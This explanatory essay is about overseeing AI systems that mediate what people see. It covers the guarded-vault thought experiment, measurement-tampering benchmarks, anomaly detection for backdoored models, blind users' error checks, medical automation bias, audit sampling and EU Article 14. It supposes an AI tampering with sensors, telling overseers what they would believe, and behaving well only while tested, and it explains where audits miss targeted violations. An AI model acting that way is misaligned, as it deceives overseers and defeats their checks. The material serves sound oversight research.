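In one thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A *predictor* uses the current camera picture and a planned sequence of actions to predict the video the camera will record. The AI searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the video. One plan might stop a thief. Another might let the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. Both videos show a diamond, so the search doesn't favor the plan that stops the thief.

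An invariant defined on sensor data fails in the same way. Suppose a camera headset has to display protected regions exactly as the camera records them, but the AI also controls the camera's exposure. The camera image *c*(*w*, *a*) then depends on both the world *w* and the AI's action *a*. If the AI raises the exposure until low sun washes out the cyclist, the display still matches the camera image and the check passes. An AI that loses points for every violation could learn to do this, because a check that detects no cyclist reports no violation.

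More sensors would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues support using them but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that fools every sensor, and because they think it is dangerous to race against one's own AI. They want a method that works in the worst case. A windscreen display can do much less than the AI in the vault, so its designers can make tampering much harder by having a separate, simple program control the cameras. That becomes more difficult if the AI also steers the car, since it then decides where the cameras point.

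Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the predictor. To predict that the video will show a diamond after the theft, its calculations must represent the picture placed in front of the lens. They imagine adding a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

This training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor has worked out, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers whenever people judge the case correctly, but only the direct translator reports tampering that is good enough to fool people. Any mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. A mediator trained to answer "Have you hidden anything important?" could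 therefore learn to give whatever answer its users would believe.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the thought experiment into tests for language models. Each example comes with several measurements meant to show whether an outcome occurred. In a trusted set of simple examples, the measurements are always right. In a larger, harder set, they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome didn't occur. A detector has to tell these false successes from real ones without seeing the true answers for the harder set.

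| Test | Outcome that matters | How every measurement can be wrong | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program still contains a "diamond" object | Code swaps in a look-alike or rewrites the checks | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes a required profit | The AI plans to forge bank records | Three techniques beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
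| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Other conditions trigger similar edits | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | A faulty program passes its tests | The baselines did best |

No technique matched a detector trained on the true answers. The most consistent one relied on failed tampering. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered, so the technique trains a detector to recognise such examples, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that fooled every measurement. In a car, the detector would learn from moments when the radar detects a cyclist and the camera doesn't. The technique requires several measurements and tampering that sometimes fails visibly. Roger and colleagues also wrote or generated the tampering in advance, so the tests don't show what tampering an AI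 would come up with during training.

Other researchers look at how a prediction arises. A predictor may produce the same video whether a diamond is still in its vault or the camera has been tampered with. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to distinguish the two cases by the process inside the predictor, which would differ. EleutherAI tested this on "quirky" models, which answered accurately when a prompt began with one name and used an unreliable rule when it began with another. A simple detector scored 0.95 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a later study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks. They consider the technique potentially useful when little is at stake, but not yet ready for high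 stakes.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make small random changes to a model's weights and track its errors. If the model processes a new input using the same internal mechanisms as it uses for a set of trusted examples, its errors on both should rise and fall together. The method scored above 0.98 on language models with *backdoors* (hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour), including models trained to disguise their internal activity.

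These scores overstate how useful a detector would be in a car. They give the probability that it ranks a random normal case and a random abnormal one correctly. Suppose the detector's outputs for both kinds of case are normally distributed with equal spread, and the manufacturer accepts false alarms on 1% of normal cases. A detector that scores 0.95 then catches 50% of the abnormal cases, and one that scores 0.98 catches about 72%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the better detector catches only 43%. Backdoors are also easier to study than tampering because researchers plant them and know which inputs trigger them. For now, such a detector could help inspectors choose which recordings to review, but a driver shouldn't have to rely on it to reveal a missing cyclist.

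## What people can still check

A driver who doubts a windscreen display can look past it at the road, but someone wearing a camera headset can see only the picture it displays. Let *w*₁ be a street with a cyclist and *w*₂ the same street without one. If *M*(*w*₁, *r*) = *M*(*w*₂, *r*), the wearer sees the same view either way, and studying it more carefully won't reveal the cyclist. The wearer needs evidence from another source, such as a sound, a touch, a later event or another person.

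Users can check what the mediator shows them in the moment, by lifting the headset or reaching out a hand, or afterwards, by comparing what it displayed with what happened. Only a check in the moment can prevent an imminent accident, but it usually depends on the user suspecting something. Outsiders such as auditors can compare many people's views with the original recordings without first suspecting a problem, and they can find patterns that no single user could see.

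### People without an unmediated view

Blind people who use AI to describe their surroundings come closest to living with a mediator they can't switch off. *Sighted by Default* (2025) criticises current assistants for being built on the assumption that users can check the output by eye.

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. They took photos, heard a one-sentence description of each and asked follow-up questions. The researchers then compared the answers with the photos. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), four models identified household products in 1,859 photos taken by blind people. *SceneScout* (2025) tested descriptions of street-view images, and *ADCanvas* (2026)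 counted false answers about videos.

| Study | What the AI described | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues | Photos, in one sentence | 8% |
| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues | Photos, in answer to questions | 22% |
| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues | Text and graphics in photos, in answer to questions | 35% |
| Garg and colleagues, best model | Products in clear photos | 2% |
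| Garg and colleagues, best model | Products in blurred, tilted or badly framed photos | 25% |
| *SceneScout* | Street-view images | 28% |
| *ADCanvas* | Videos, in answer to questions | 6% |

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. The range of results matters more than any single figure, because users can't tell which row of the table applies to them. A blind person, for example, may not know that a photo is blurred. Sighted people could describe the flawed photos that Garg and colleagues used, so the photos contained enough information, but all four models failed on some products.

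The errors were also hard to notice by listening. GPT-4o gave wrong cooking times and addresses, and misread medicine doses, for example as 100 milligrams instead of 200. It declined some questions about sensitive text, but tended to answer confidently when text was unreadable.

Participants rated the app's trustworthiness at an average of 3.76 out of 5. They gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 completed diary entries, but the researchers found 122 wrong or partly wrong answers. The counts aren't exactly comparable, since one entry could contain several questions and some entries had no rating, but the gap suggests that many errors went unnoticed. The app's opening sentence was usually right, which may have made people more willing to believe the less reliable answers that followed.

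### How blind users find errors

People can catch some mistakes immediately by touch, smell or common sense. For example, a description that puts an accordion in a kitchen sounds wrong. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people assembled and operated products by following instructions that an AI had rewritten. When the AI invented a part, they searched for it without success. When it switched to a different step, they usually noticed and asked again. Errors in the order of steps were more disruptive, because people often had to undo several steps before continuing.

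People discover other errors only through their consequences. One person surveyed by Garg and colleagues used a lotion that the AI had misidentified, and learned of the white film on their skin when somebody mentioned it. Another phoned the pharmacy because a prescription was taking suspiciously long to finish. In the diary study, an app reported no blue mould on a piece of cheese, but a friend nearby saw some.

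Asking a sighted person is the most dependable check, but more than half of the 86 people in the survey rarely or never did so when identifying products. About 56% mostly or always relied on AI alone when personal privacy mattered most, so sighted people may be least likely to see errors about intimate or embarrassing matters. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports that blind software professionals turned to AI partly to avoid asking colleagues for help, but then had to ask colleagues to check the AI.

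Getting a second opinion from another model is quicker. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested this approach with 15 blind participants and nine deliberately difficult images. Some images came with a single description, while others came with nine from three models, either as a plain list or as a digest showing where the models disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes per image to name claims they considered unreliable.

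| | One description | List of nine | Digest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so the totals don't show that people caught a larger share. But people had better reasons for doubt when they saw several descriptions. At least 94% of their flags then rested on disagreement between descriptions, whereas with a single description they mostly flagged a lack of detail, which is a poor sign of falsehood. Comparing descriptions can't reveal a mistake that all the models make, and a digest written by AI also mediates what people see.

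Exploring an image piece by piece may also help. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a study in which blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image in layers by touch than when they heard a caption.

People with some sight have a much better check because they can compare the AI's output with what they see. In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people with low vision a phone app that outlined or coloured kerbs, pavements, vehicles and other objects in the camera view. All 12 found errors this way during a week of outdoor use. Two reported that the app sometimes coloured a step as part of the pavement, which hid the drop. A white cane can detect such a step, and all six participants who carried one kept using it.

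Three participants also found an unplanned use for the app. It coloured only the surface of the pavement, so a crack or a metal cord appeared as a hole in the colour, even though the app couldn't recognise either. When they saw a hole, they knew to look more closely.

Rain made kerbs harder to distinguish from the pavement for both the participants and the app, so participants were less able to check the app when it was more likely to be wrong.

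### Experts and wrong advice

Regulators often assign oversight to trained professionals, hoping they will catch what ordinary users miss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments that test this in medicine.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

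| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a real product would be, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

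An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark something. In an eye-tracking study, ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they found a median of 71% without prompts and 39% with them. A driver might similarly assume that an unhighlighted cyclist is harmless. If prompts raised detection by 5 percentage points for cancers the AI marked and lowered it by 32 points for those it didn't, using the AI would reduce overall detection once it missed more than 5/37, or about 14%, of cancers.

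Telling people about the danger may not be enough. Forty-four physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The study included no physicians without the training, so the training may still have reduced the effect.

These results don't count against all assistance. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Sánchez suggests that whether assistance helps depends partly on how easily people can check the output. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a finished diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. That would also fit a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without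 it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians apparently couldn't tell when to accept its advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

A mediator should therefore point to things the user can inspect. A driver can check an outline around a cyclist by looking at the cyclist, but can check the message "Road clear" only by repeating the entire search.

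### Skill after the assistance stops

Switching a mediator off is a useful check only if the person can still manage without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked at whether doctors had lost skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

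All 19 doctors were experienced, and the fall persisted after statistical adjustment for other factors. But patients weren't randomly assigned, and the two groups may have differed in ways the records didn't capture. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* contrasts the result with a prospective trial that found no change in skill. Results may also depend on what researchers count. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Norwegian trial, counts colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so it could miss a decline limited to smaller polyps.

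Even a small loss of skill would weaken a safety test that uses the unmediated view as its standard. Suppose drivers miss 10% of cyclists through a plain windscreen and 18% with a display on. The display adds 8 percentage points and fails a 5-point limit. If years of using displays raise the plain-windscreen figure to 16%, the same display adds only 2 points and passes, although drivers using it still miss 18% of cyclists. Regulators could avoid this by keeping the original figure as the baseline, or by measuring a new one on drivers who don't normally use a display.

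People can also keep up the skill by practising. A hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without AI and track what each doctor finds. Those patients would miss whatever benefit the AI brings, so the hospital should schedule only as many of these procedures as it needs to detect a decline.

### Hospitals that see through software

*The Self-Determining Eye*, a 2026 essay, applies the same worry to institutions. It starts from Scott Alexander's story about an earring that whispers perfect advice until its wearer stops deliberating. The earring's wearer can at least notice being advised. The essay then imagines a contact lens that labels and ranks whatever is in view, so its wearer experiences the result as the world and never has a chance to accept or refuse advice.

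The essay's real example is a medical-records company it calls "Legendary". Its software determines what a clinician sees first about a patient and what takes several clicks to reach, and it calculates risk scores in the background. An institution with a "self-determining eye" could work out what it would conclude without its tools. The essay argues that hospitals are losing this ability because the people who would evaluate the software already see their patients through it.

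Its evidence matches the history of a sepsis model from Epic, a large American medical records company. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. Epic released the model in 2017, and Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency* notes that the model's secrecy made it hard to evaluate. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when outside researchers published a test on 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

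Those figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 hospital stays:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 |

Staff would soon notice the 159 false alarms, but the 44 missed cases are much harder to notice because they are scattered among hundreds of other patients who had no alert. To estimate the miss rate, someone would have to review the records of patients the model did not flag.

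The evaluation also counts against the strongest version of the essay's claim, because outsiders were able to check the model against evidence it had not produced, such as the laboratory results and diagnoses in the records. The essay replies that hospitals had by then built the model into their staffing and habits, which made it hard to act on the finding.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. Much of its apparent accuracy may have come from doctors' own suspicions, which show up in the tests they order. A doctor could therefore have taken a high score as independent confirmation when it partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion.

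The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The Michigan researchers used records from 2018 to 2020, so their result doesn't describe the revised version.

Hospitals can protect their own judgement by asking doctors to record an estimate before they see the software's score. If the two differ, the doctor has a reason to look again, and the hospital gradually collects evidence about which is right more often. This takes time, so it may work better for a sample of patients than for all of them.

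### What each safeguard can catch

| Safeguard | Who can use it | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the unmediated view | The user, in the moment | Lasting omissions | Brief omissions, and anything the camera didn't capture |
| Indicator that software can't suppress | The user and bystanders, in the moment | A mediator or camera that is on when people think it is off | What the mediator changed |
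| Second sensor or model | The device or user, in the moment | Errors that the two don't share | Errors that they do share |
| Log of what the mediator hid | The user or an investigator, afterwards | Removals the software carried out knowingly | Objects it never recognised |
| Random comparison of raw and mediated views | Auditors | Common violations | Rare or targeted violations |

Switching to raw video reveals an omission only if the wearer checks while it is happening. Suppose a headset wearer checks the raw video for two seconds every ten minutes, and the headset hides a cyclist for three seconds at a random moment. The chance that the check overlaps with the omission is (2 + 3)/600, or less than 1%. Checking when suspicious would work better, but people overestimate how well they notice alterations, so they will seldom be suspicious at the right time. The switch works much better for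 an exit sign that stays hidden all evening, because a single look on arrival can reveal it. Like the control that restores a ship's standard chart, the switch should bypass the AI.

An indicator lamp is trustworthy only if its wiring makes it hard to defeat. In 2013, Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway of Johns Hopkins University showed that they could reprogram the camera firmware in some older MacBooks to turn on the camera without lighting the warning lamp. A lamp on the same power line as the camera is harder to defeat. A similar lamp on a headset could show whether the wearer is seeing raw or edited video. It would also help with accidental confusion. Two people in the NavSight study had set the background to full darkness and mistook the black screen for a fault, one of them for three days.

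A second sensor or model adds little if it fails in the same conditions. If two detectors each miss 5% of cyclists independently, both miss the same cyclist 0.25% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.6%,

about ten times as high. Two cameras in the dark are likely to be correlated, whereas a camera and a radar should be less so. The white cane is such a good partner for a phone camera because it doesn't depend on light at all. Some blind people also use medicine labels with a radio chip, which a device can read aloud without interpreting a picture.

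A log can quickly become too long to read. A headset that removes one object every six seconds produces 600 entries an hour. If the wearer asks the AI to summarise them, the wearer is again relying on the system being checked. A simple separate program could instead list only the removals that involved a protected kind of object. The log should also record on whose behalf the software hid each item, since the wearer can't tell this from what the headset shows.

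### How many views an auditor needs

Auditors can draw displayed views at random and compare each with the raw recording. If a share *p* of views contains a violation, the chance of finding at least one in *n* independent samples is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when violations are rare.

| Violations | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 30 seconds per sample |
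|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 views | About 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 25,000 hours |

Reviewing 3,000 samples is feasible, but they have to come from different moments because 3,000 successive frames at 30 frames a second cover only 100 seconds of one person's day. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation. A reviewer who recognises 60% of them needs about 5,000 samples.

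An auditor who finds no violations in 3,000 sampled views can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A product that displays 10 million views a day could still hide protected facts in thousands of them. If the true rate were one in a million, there would be about ten violations a day, and an audit of 3,000 views would have a 0.3% chance of finding any.

Targeted violations are rare across all users even when they are common for the people they affect. Suppose a mediator hides a protected fact in 1 of every 1,000 views, but only for the 1% of users who live in one town. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, so an auditor would need about 300,000 random samples to be likely to catch a violation. An auditor who knew which town to check would need only about 3,000 samples from there.

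Auditors are more likely to find violations if they sample more heavily where violations are likely. Suppose an independent detector finds a person close to displayed content in 2% of views, and those views contain 80% of violations. If 1 in 1,000 views overall contains a violation, the rate among those views is 4%, and 74 samples from them give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Auditors should still sample some of the other views, because the detector will miss some people and whoever designs a targeted violation may know where auditors look.

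Software may also behave well only while somebody is testing it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and reduce their emissions during it. To prevent a headset's AI from doing something similar, a separate chip should choose which frames to check at random after the headset has displayed them, using numbers the AI can't read. The chip would keep only those frames, to protect bystanders. If the AI controls the camera, the guarded-vault problem remains, because the raw recording may be misleading too.

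### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
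- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two qualified people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Two people looking at the same enhanced picture could easily make the same mistake, so the rule works best if at least one of them can see the original.

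Most consumer mediators fall outside the article. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the high-risk uses, including safety components in transport infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots.

| System | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Sepsis predictor, or AI that reconstructs MRI scans | Probably, as medical software that needs outside certification |
| AI that prioritises emergency patients | Yes, as a listed use |
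| Glasses that identify strangers or read their emotions | Possibly, depending on the intended use |
| AI windscreen display | Not directly; EU lawmakers must take the requirements into account in future vehicle rules |
| Message summaries, ordinary smart glasses, scene description for blind people | Generally not |

The requirements don't yet apply to any of them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules for listed stand-alone uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and left the duty of human oversight unchanged. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and that Brussels has mainly gained time.

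Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that organisations can acquire a provider's duties by repurposing someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. A hospital that turned a general chatbot into a tool for prioritising emergency patients, for example, would have to build in the oversight itself.

Article 14 covers the overseer's understanding and powers, but it doesn't expressly require evidence from outside the system. A provider could offer a clear dashboard, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button that all depend on the same recogniser. The overseer could then intervene but would have no way of knowing when to do so. The technical standards that spell out the article's requirements could call for at least one source of evidence that the AI can't alter, such as raw recordings, a separate sensor or regular audits by outsiders.
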